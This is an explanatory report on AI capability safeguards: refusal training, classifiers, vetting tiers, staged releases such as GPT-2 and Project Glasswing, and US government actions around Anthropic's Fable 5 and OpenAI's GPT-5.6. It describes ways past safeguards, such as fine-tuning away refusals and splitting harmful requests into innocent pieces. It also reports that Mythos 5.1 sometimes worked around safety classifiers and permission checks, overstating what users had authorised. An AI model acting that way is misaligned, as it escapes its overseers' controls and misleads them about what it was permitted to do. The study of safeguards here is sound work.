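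Developers can also train a model to decline harmful requests. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported testing Claude Fable 5.1 on such requests in seven languages with the separate production safeguards off. With training alone, the model gave harmless answers to 94.7% of them through the API. The figure was 99.5% on Anthropic's own website, where it also had standing instructions on how to behave. It declined almost no harmless requests in either setting. Anthropic graded strictly, and in a typical failure the model declined to give an injection dose but then described how to make the injection safer in more detail than the graders allowed.

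Anyone with the weights can cheaply undo this training, as researchers did with Llama 2-Chat. Toh and Jain also cite a study in which retraining on harmless data accidentally weakened its effects. Another group removed them from a hosted model through the developer's customisation service, though a developer can detect this and close the account. Commey still sees some value in removable safeguards because they can deter casual misusers who won't bother to remove them. The safeguards also get in the way of legitimate users, so he recommends measuring the two effects separately.

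### Controlling the requests

A classifier blocks some of a model's traffic without changing the model. Fable 5.1's defence against hacking has two stages. A small detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and its output and the probe's result together determine which ones to block. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by other AI systems, with an emphasis on long tasks. Such a classifier fails when an attacker makes a harmful request look innocent or splits it into pieces that are innocent individually.

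When a classifier blocks a request, the developer can pass it to a weaker model instead of ending the conversation. A user blocked by mistake then gets a worse answer rather than none. A harmful request still carries whatever risk the weaker model poses, so the developer must first be satisfied that this model is safe enough.

Developers can restrict what users do with a strong model by limiting the tools through which they use it. Anthropic's Claude Security, for example, scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that enterprise customers can use Claude Security without joining a vetting programme. The product's narrow purpose partly substitutes for vetting, though an attacker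 could also use a flaw found in widely used code.

Limits on the number of requests help staff notice a pattern of misuse, but an attacker can get round them by using many accounts. Monitoring across requests requires the developer to keep a record of them. Anthropic keeps data from Fable and Mythos for 30 days by default. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* pointed out that regulated industries need to opt out of this retention. Anthropic has since begun testing a system that monitors records stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

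None of these outside controls survives publication of the weights.

### One model, sold as Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, Anthropic began releasing models under two names, each with its own set of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. The first pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, came two months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. The American government suspended Fable 5, which returned on 1 July with an extra classifier, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). The 5.1 pair followed on 1 September and the 5.2 pair on 9 November.

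The table combines the rules that Anthropic published for Fable between August and November:

| Request | Who answers a Fable user | Route to fewer restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Find flaws in source code | Fable | None needed |
| Find flaws in a compiled program | Opus 4.8, a weaker model | Cyber Verification Program |
| Write an exploit or test a network by attacking it | Opus 4.8 | Cyber Verification Program |
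| Explain a lab result or teach biology | Fable, apart from false alarms | None needed |
| Research in virology, toxicology or molecular design | Opus 5 | Life Sciences Verification Program |

Letting a model work on source code but not on compiled programs is an attempt to favour defenders. A company's defenders usually have the source code, which is the form programmers write, for their own software. Attackers more often have only the compiled version that customers run. The restriction still blocks some honest work, such as checking a supplier's program for flaws.

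Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that this redirection is automatic in most of the company's applications, but developers using the API must set it up themselves. Anthropic can also adjust the safeguards one subject at a time. In June, The Decoder reported a plan to give selected biologists Fable 5 without its biology safeguards but with its cyber safeguards still on.

One restriction on Fable and Mythos 5.2, unlike the others, comes from training. Anthropic limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Anthropic says that performance in those areas stayed close to that of Opus 5.5 and that related skills such as coding did not suffer. Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, even vetted users can't get the gains that were left out in training.

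### What the system card measures

Anthropic tested the 5.1 model's cybersecurity abilities with the safeguards off. With some of the Firefox browser's usual protections also removed, the model wrote working exploits for known flaws in the browser's code in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5.

Anthropic did not publish separate scores for Fable 5.1 on these tests. The model's classifiers fired consistently across all of them, so Anthropic concluded that a Fable user would get nearly the same performance as an Opus 4.8 user. That conclusion is fair for users whose requests make their aim clear, as in the benchmark tasks, but attackers have good reason to hide theirs.

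Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to use Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions its testers got one by asking Fable for harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. The testers could check this by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone, with the same amount of human effort.

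Another company, Gray Swan, used an automated attacker to try 200 harmful or dual-use queries and got useful answers to two. Anthropic found no "critical severity" way past the safeguards, meaning one that is easy to find and use, works on many tasks and greatly increases what an attacker can do. It does not expect its classifiers to be perfect.

Anthropic also found through internal monitoring that, in rare cases, Mythos 5.1 itself worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Developers design these safeguards mainly to stop malicious users, but should also test them against the model.

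### GPT-6 Astra's reserved functions

OpenAI narrowed GPT-6 Astra, its Critical-rated model, by reserving the most advanced cyber functions for a small group. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) had reported in June that OpenAI already gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

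A benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a score of 61% for GPT-6 Cyber on a cybersecurity test where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Each developer's score comes from a different set of tasks, so the figures don't show which model is more capable at cyberattacks.

OpenAI's Critical level describes what a model can do, and withholding some functions from the public does not change that. The public gets a less dangerous product, but anyone who stole the weights would get the full model. OpenAI's staff and automated systems may also use it with fewer restrictions. Filtering customers' requests would not have stopped the July break-in at Hugging Face, for instance. A developer that sells a restricted version of a Critical model still needs strong protection for the weights and close monitoring of its own use of the model.

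The company must also decide which cyber functions count as advanced. Searching for a flaw is the first step in both repairing software and attacking it. A developer could allow the search and restrict exploit writing, but defenders sometimes need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix at once.

### What blocking costs

Suppose Heron 2 receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones, and lets five harmful requests through. Because harmful requests are so rare, only about one blocked request in 54 is harmful, even though the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

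Two stages can produce the same result with less compute. If a lightweight probe flags 98% of harmful requests and 5% of the rest, the second classifier processes only about 50,000 requests. If it then blocks 97% of the harmful requests it receives and 10% of the legitimate ones, the system again blocks 95 harmful requests and 5,000 legitimate ones.

The developer could also make the classifier stricter. If it caught 99% of harmful requests but wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate ones, it would block four more harmful requests and about 15,000 more legitimate ones. That would be worthwhile if any of the four could have led to a biological weapon, but not if they would have caused only minor nuisances.

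Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the rules behind the classifier, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the August update cut redirected biology requests by about 85%.

Cybersecurity blocks have also become less frequent. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer blocks per session, and in early testing Fable 5.2 cut them by about another 60%. If both figures reflect similar use, these users now see about a sixth as many blocks as they did at first.

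A classifier may block fewer requests because it has improved or because the developer has chosen to permit more. Part of the reduction in blocks in Fable 5.1 came from a decision to allow searches for flaws in source code. Fable 5.1 was about as hard for Anthropic's automated attacker to break as Fable 5, which suggests that the change did not weaken the remaining safeguards much. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before.

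It is also hard to compare developers by how often their classifiers trigger. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's classifiers triggered on 5% of the FrontierBench benchmark with that model, down from 42%, while those on OpenAI's Sol never did. He thinks such a drop justifies catching 99% of harmful requests instead of 100%. But OpenAI's classifiers could have triggered less because they are more accurate or because they are more permissive. To tell which, a reader would need to know how many harmful requests each company missed.

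### Who bears the cost, and how they can appeal

Wrong blocks affect some users more than others. Suppose Heron 2 receives a million requests, of which 5,000 are wrongly blocked. If security engineers and biologists send 20,000 of the requests and get 4,500 of the wrong blocks, they would have 22.5% of their requests wrongly blocked, compared with about 0.05% for everyone else. The 0.5% average doesn't show this difference, and neither does Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch.

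Adding a volume limit can further harm legitimate users whom the classifier already blocks by mistake. An attacker who gets past the classifier 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. If the developer suspends any account after three blocks, the attacker's chance falls to 14% per account. But a security engineer who has 22.5% of her requests blocked would be suspended after about 13 requests on average.

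Biologists lose the model's help with the subject they know best. Researchers have to grow a dangerous virus to make some vaccines against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. A classifier can't easily distinguish such work from an attempt to make a weapon. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

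Security teams have a different complaint, which is that attackers won't wait for them. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said that giving a capability to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Some users respond by switching to other models. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. If they move to a model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic loses a customer and the block makes no one safer.

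When Fable 5 launched, it had a limit that gave users worse help with building competing frontier models without telling them. Users could not appeal a limit they didn't know about, and a researcher affected by it might have blamed her own work. By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had revised the model's system card to describe a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model, as its other classifiers do.

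Professionals' main remedy is to apply to one of the two verification programmes. This suits a laboratory with months of planned work better than a company under attack, because few companies arrange special access for an attack they don't expect, and they have little time to apply once it has begun. thezvi was still surprised that Hugging Face, as he understood the reports, had responded to its July breach using the ordinary commercial version of Claude when it could have applied for an exemption.

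Heron 2's developer could offer a faster appeal alongside its vetting programme. The developer would tell a blocked user which broad rule applied, but not which words triggered it, since an attacker could use those to reword the request. The user could then explain the work, and a person would decide within a day, or within an hour for a security team responding to an attack. If reviewers granted 400 of 500 appeals, the developer would have evidence of where its classifier was too strict, although the count would leave out users who gave up without appealing.

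## Admitting users in stages

Even with a classifier and an appeal for blocked users, Heron 2's developer doesn't know how hard some customers will try to get past its safeguards. It can learn more, at less risk, by admitting a few customers before the rest. First it has to settle six things:

- Who enters first. The company picks 40 makers of hospital software, which have products to repair and would not want to lose their access.
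- What they agree to. They may use Heron 2 only on their own code, must name everyone who has a login, and must report strange behaviour within a day.
- What the company monitors. Staff review every session in which Heron 2 writes an attack, and ask the customer whether it has repaired the flaw.
- What evidence permits the next stage. Customers must complete a set number of sessions without a severe event, which here means that Heron 2 helps someone break into a network without the owner's permission.
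- What sends the model back a stage. After one severe event, the newest group loses access until staff have found the cause.
- Who decides. The safety officer can shrink the group alone, but enlarging it takes a vote of the board's committee.

In their best-known staged releases, OpenAI and Anthropic were clearer about who could get access than about what evidence would lead them to extend it to more people or take it away from some.

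### GPT-2's four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, partly because it feared people would use it to write fake news. It released the versions from smallest to largest, measured in parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The largest came out on 5 November 2019 (Synced, 2019).

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published or shared with it |
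|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Samples of GPT-2's text and a first tool for detecting such text |
| August | 774 million | Early access to the largest version for four research groups |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detection tool |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2's staged release, says the gaps between releases gave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Researchers at Cornell tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and a group at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. Others at Oregon and Texas looked for bias and tried to detect the model's output. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan to release the largest one, but it didn't say how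 bad either would have to be.

In November, OpenAI reported that readers had given the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. It treated the small increase over the 774-million version as a reason to release the largest model. But a developer that compares each model only with the previous one can justify a long series of small steps, and the last two steps together had raised the score by 0.84.

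The Middlebury group showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's new detection tool identified about 95% of the largest model's text, although the company had written in August that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but people ran GPT-2 on their own machines, so the company had no logs of how they used it.

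Withholding the largest version also gave less and less protection. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI completed the staged release partly to give other developers a full example of one. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released its own text generator in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

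OpenAI could have stopped GPT-2's staged release at any point, but it couldn't have withdrawn a version it had already released. Solaiman found in 2023 that developers had limited or closed access to language models more often since GPT-2. A developer that hosts its model can admit more users at each stage instead of releasing a larger version, and can reverse a stage if needed. Meta, for example, took down a public demo of its Galactica language model within three days.

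### Project Glasswing

Anthropic staged access to Claude Mythos Preview by organisation. On 7 April 2026, it announced access for 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and for more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for defensive security work, such as finding flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report within 90 days (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

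Anthropic stated that the restriction did not come from its safety policy, so outsiders could not use the policy to predict who would get access, how long the first stage would last or what would end it.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a newsletter article, compares the model's launch with GPT-2's in 2019 and finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in both, though it accepts that Anthropic's caution may be justified. The evidence of danger was much stronger for Mythos Preview than for GPT-2. Mythos Preview had found a flaw, unnoticed for 27 years, that could be used to crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks.

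On 22 May, in an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs were much slower than discovery. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and the model had rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged about 91% to be real and 62% to be high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Giving the model to more partners might have added to the backlog of unrepaired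 flaws.

These figures measure what defenders gained. Anthropic didn't report how many sessions the partners had run or how many involved misuse, and an outsider would need both numbers to judge the risk of admitting more users.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced places for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that the company had not yet developed the highly robust safeguards needed for a general release of such a capable model.

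A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the company had made its safeguards deliberately conservative, which may explain why it felt able to go ahead. But Anthropic hadn't specified a test for "highly robust", so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had met its condition or relaxed it. It also offered Glasswing members an upgrade to Mythos 5, a new model about which their two months of work with Mythos Preview provided only indirect evidence.

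### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. A week after Anthropic launched Glasswing, OpenAI announced that it would expand its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. People who prove their identity get existing models with fewer restrictions. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), they do this with a photo of a government ID, but must apply separately for the best security tools. Those tools include GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs. OpenAI first gave this model only to vetted organisations and researchers.

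OpenAI gives the example of a request for code that exploits a known flaw in some web software. By default, GPT-5.5 declines and may instead offer a tool for finding vulnerable computers. For a verified user, it writes the exploit as a demonstration.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wants to use objective criteria and, over time, automated checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who can use them.

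A company can admit far more people by checking identities than Anthropic could by selecting partners. An identity check also helps the company identify whom to ban after an attack, but it reveals little about what a new user intends. The check therefore works best if the company can also see how people use the model. OpenAI warns that it may limit access for customers whose data it doesn't keep, or who reach the model through another company's platform.

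Anthropic has since adopted a similar approach. In October 2026, it reorganised its Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing's members into the top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed these rules in early December:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
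| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals need a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Firms that apply for Red Team Access must show evidence of their work and carry out background checks. The American government helps review applications for Specialized Access. The tiers give different people different permissions. They aren't stages, because success at one tier isn't enough to move a user up to the next.

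### How large can the next stage be?

Suppose Heron 2's first customers complete *n* sessions without a severe event. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. If the next stage has *m* sessions, it could bring up to 3*m*/*n* severe events on average. That is three events if the stage has as many sessions as came before it, and 30 if it has ten times as many.

If each of the 40 software makers runs 250 sessions in the first month, the company will have 10,000 clean sessions. Suppose it then admits 1,000 vetted companies, which run 250,000 sessions in the second month. It would have to be ready for up to 75 severe events. If its staff can investigate and contain only six a month, no stage may have more than twice as many sessions as all the earlier ones combined:

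| Month | Companies with access | Sessions | Clean sessions beforehand | Upper limit on expected severe events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10,000 | 0 | No estimate |
| 2 | 80 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 6 |
| 3 | 240 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 6 |
| 4 | 720 | 180,000 | 90,000 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250,000 | 270,000 | 3 |

This plan delays full access for the 1,000 companies by three months and assumes that no severe events occur in any month. After one severe event in the first 10,000 sessions, the upper limit for the second month would rise from six to about nine. If the engineers then changed the model or its classifier, they would have to restart at least part of the count for the new candidate.

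The company also has to notice severe events. If its monitoring detects only half of them, 10,000 apparently clean sessions provide only as much evidence as 5,000 with perfect detection, and the upper limit for the second month doubles to 12.

Five clean months wouldn't justify a general release on their own. If the public ran 10 million sessions in the first month, the 520,000 clean sessions so far would be consistent with up to about 58 severe events. If one such event could shut a hospital for weeks, even six would be far too many. To keep that upper limit at 0.1 events, the company could make each stage only a thirtieth as large as all earlier stages combined, so access would hardly grow. For harms that bad, the company needs direct evidence that its safeguards stop attackers, or it should sell the public a narrower model.

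### Why early users may not resemble later ones

The plan also assumes that new customers will behave like the old ones. The first 40 have reputations to protect, know that the company is watching and work mostly on their own code. If one in 1,000 later customers is an attacker, the first 40 have a 96% chance of including none. A first month without misuse would then be good evidence of how software makers behave, but the company would learn almost nothing from it about attackers.

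The company can hire people to attack Heron 2 through ordinary accounts and count their sessions separately. It can also admit a random sample of the next stage's applicants early. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral third party, such as a "staged release board", choose the early users to cover a wider range of uses. This would also reassure outside auditors who might fear losing access for publishing unflattering results.

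Some harms take longer than a month to appear. An attacker may use Heron 2 to find a flaw in January and exploit it in June, after the company has recorded five months without an incident. Solaiman notes that staged releases have no standard length and that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### Large firms and allies first

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for early access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. A security company that gets the model can find flaws its competitors miss, and the developer gains a paying customer. The same firms often get early access from more than one developer. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* lists five of Glasswing's 11 launch partners, including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, among OpenAI's participants.

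*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, asks who sets the access tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse rejected applicants have. It warns that excluded countries may build their own models or rely more on Chinese models with published weights.

The best reply is that a repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. If a developer can supervise only 50 partners, it should choose those whose software the most people depend on. This argument is strong for the Linux Foundation but weaker for a bank, whose repairs mainly protect itself and its customers. Nor do repairs to widely used software help a small hospital that has written its own software or has nobody to install updates.

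Anthropic has answered some of the criticism by widening access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency got access in June. Independent researchers can now apply for Defense Access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, though Anthropic decides the second application too.

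Heron 2's developer could publish its admission criteria, reserve a quarter of the places for small organisations and foreign ones, and choose among qualified applicants by lottery. Someone outside the sales team could hear appeals. A lottery would also make the early users more like the later ones, which would improve the evidence for the next stage.

### When partners leak access

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess the model's location. The group reportedly used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating.

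Leaks become more likely as the programme admits more partners. If each partner independently had a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 partners and 87% with 200.

The developer can cancel a leaked login, but only after noticing the leak. The forum group reportedly still had access two weeks after the launch. Anthropic's programme now requires measures that would shorten or limit such a leak, such as replacing access keys at least every seven days. Its higher tiers also require company-controlled devices and a cap on users. As Solaiman points out, partners can still share a screen or a password, although even an imperfect barrier makes sharing harder.

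### Stages that never end

GPT-2's staged release ended after nine months because OpenAI had planned a last stage. Anthropic said from the start that it did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview, and Glasswing's members have since moved into a standing access tier. Customers with early access may be happy for their competitors to go without it, and a developer that already earns money from these customers has less reason to risk admitting more.

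A permanent restriction can still be right if a capability remains dangerous. In that case the company has narrowed the model, and it should tell applicants that they won't be admitted at a later stage so they can make other plans.

Heron 2's developer could give every stage an end date. By that date, the board's committee would have to admit the next group, extend the stage to a new date with written reasons, or make the restriction permanent and explain why. If the committee missed the date, the company could not admit new users or charge existing ones until the committee decided. The sales managers would have a reason to press for a decision, but not for any particular one.

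## When a government blocks or orders a change to a release

Within weeks of launching Project Glasswing in April 2026, Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the White House told it not to. There was a case for caution, since each new partner adds a way for access to leak, but the government published no order, no reasons and no date for reconsidering. Anthropic complied, though thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, found it unclear whether the White House had any legal authority over the decision. On 2 June the company announced about 150 more partners, and outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had changed their minds or set conditions.

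### The executive order of 2 June

On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with these parts:

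- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities.
- A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold.
- The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer choose those partners together.

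The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Trump's order expressly ruled out using the framework to create a mandatory licence for new models. But it left every agency's existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

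### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign employees at Anthropic's own offices in the United States. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

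Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It also argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model, because nobody knows how to make one that resists every bypass.

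The government had a stronger case than it made in its letter. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so a serious bypass of Fable's safeguards could have given the public the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserved for vetted defenders. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the government turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. If that is accurate, officials were dealing with a widely used product, a report that its safeguards could fail, and a developer that disagreed about the danger. They could not have written a general rule over a weekend.

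It is unclear how serious the bypass was. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that three less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that the demonstrated ability was already available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in its result, but the government disclosed no specific threat that would let outsiders weigh the two accounts.

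The models came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often, so if weaker models could do what the bypass had allowed, it hindered programmers more than attackers.

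The settlement went beyond the repair. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Lutnick's final letter based the decision on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on release procedures for current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. An order about one bypass therefore led to a lasting, privately negotiated agreement about later models. Another developer in the same position would not know which of these promises it had to match.

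### Government-approved customers for GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the government also became involved in OpenAI's next launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. An unnamed source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive the day before and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

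OpenAI began the preview on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organisations were approved. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that the government approved access customer by customer. This went beyond the framework in the executive order, under which developers would help select the partners. Agencies had not yet finished designing that framework. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the broad release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

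Nobody claimed a legal power to require any of this. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI agreed to the request as a short-term step but opposed making such a process the long-term default because it kept useful tools from customers and defenders. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release: tests cannot capture every way people might use the model. An outsider therefore can't tell how much the request slowed the launch.

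It is hard to know how free OpenAI was to refuse. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration since before the Fable order. But by the launch, a rival that disagreed with the government had been without its two best models for two weeks. The GPT-5.6 arrangement had one clear advantage over the Fable order, because no customer lost a tool they already depended on.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

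Lutnick's order to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for transactions that previously didn't require one. These letters are usually confidential. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Commerce had never used one to bar every foreign national in the world from a product.

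Commerce cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the department a factual basis for worrying about those services. But the regulation concerns a few countries, so it is weak support for an order that also covered Canadians.

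A larger difficulty is that Anthropic hosts both models, so its customers never receive the weights. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thinks the department lacks that power now, though lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already claims.

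Export rules also apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that an answer from Fable releases the model in this sense. The Commerce Department could reply that a foreign developer can collect enough answers to train an imitation, a process called distillation, so access eventually gives away the technology. The essay counters that engineers can also work backwards from a compiled program to its source code, yet the rules exclude compiled programs from deemed exports. Distillation also takes a very large number of requests, so it is a better reason to limit bulk use than to stop a foreign national from asking a single question.

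The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a different theory, that a single answer from a model might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This would avoid the question of whether Anthropic had released the model, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such item.

Commerce would have a stronger basis for acting if it published a rule covering all models with specified technical features. Mayer Brown says the department could use an existing category for newly controlled items. Other developers would then know which abilities required a licence, and Anthropic could not complain that the government had singled it out. In June it was hard not to suspect that it had, because Anthropic was already fighting the defence department in court.

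### The Legion lawsuit and the charge of prior restraint

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company that employs Canadian developers working from Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Its complaint, quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because competitors would continue to make progress while Legion's main development tool was offline.

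Legion argues that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers. It also argues that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which a related law on economic sanctions protects from control. Legion has limited grounds for a court challenge because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the statute ordinarily used to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff generally has to show that the department went beyond its legal authority or violated the Constitution.

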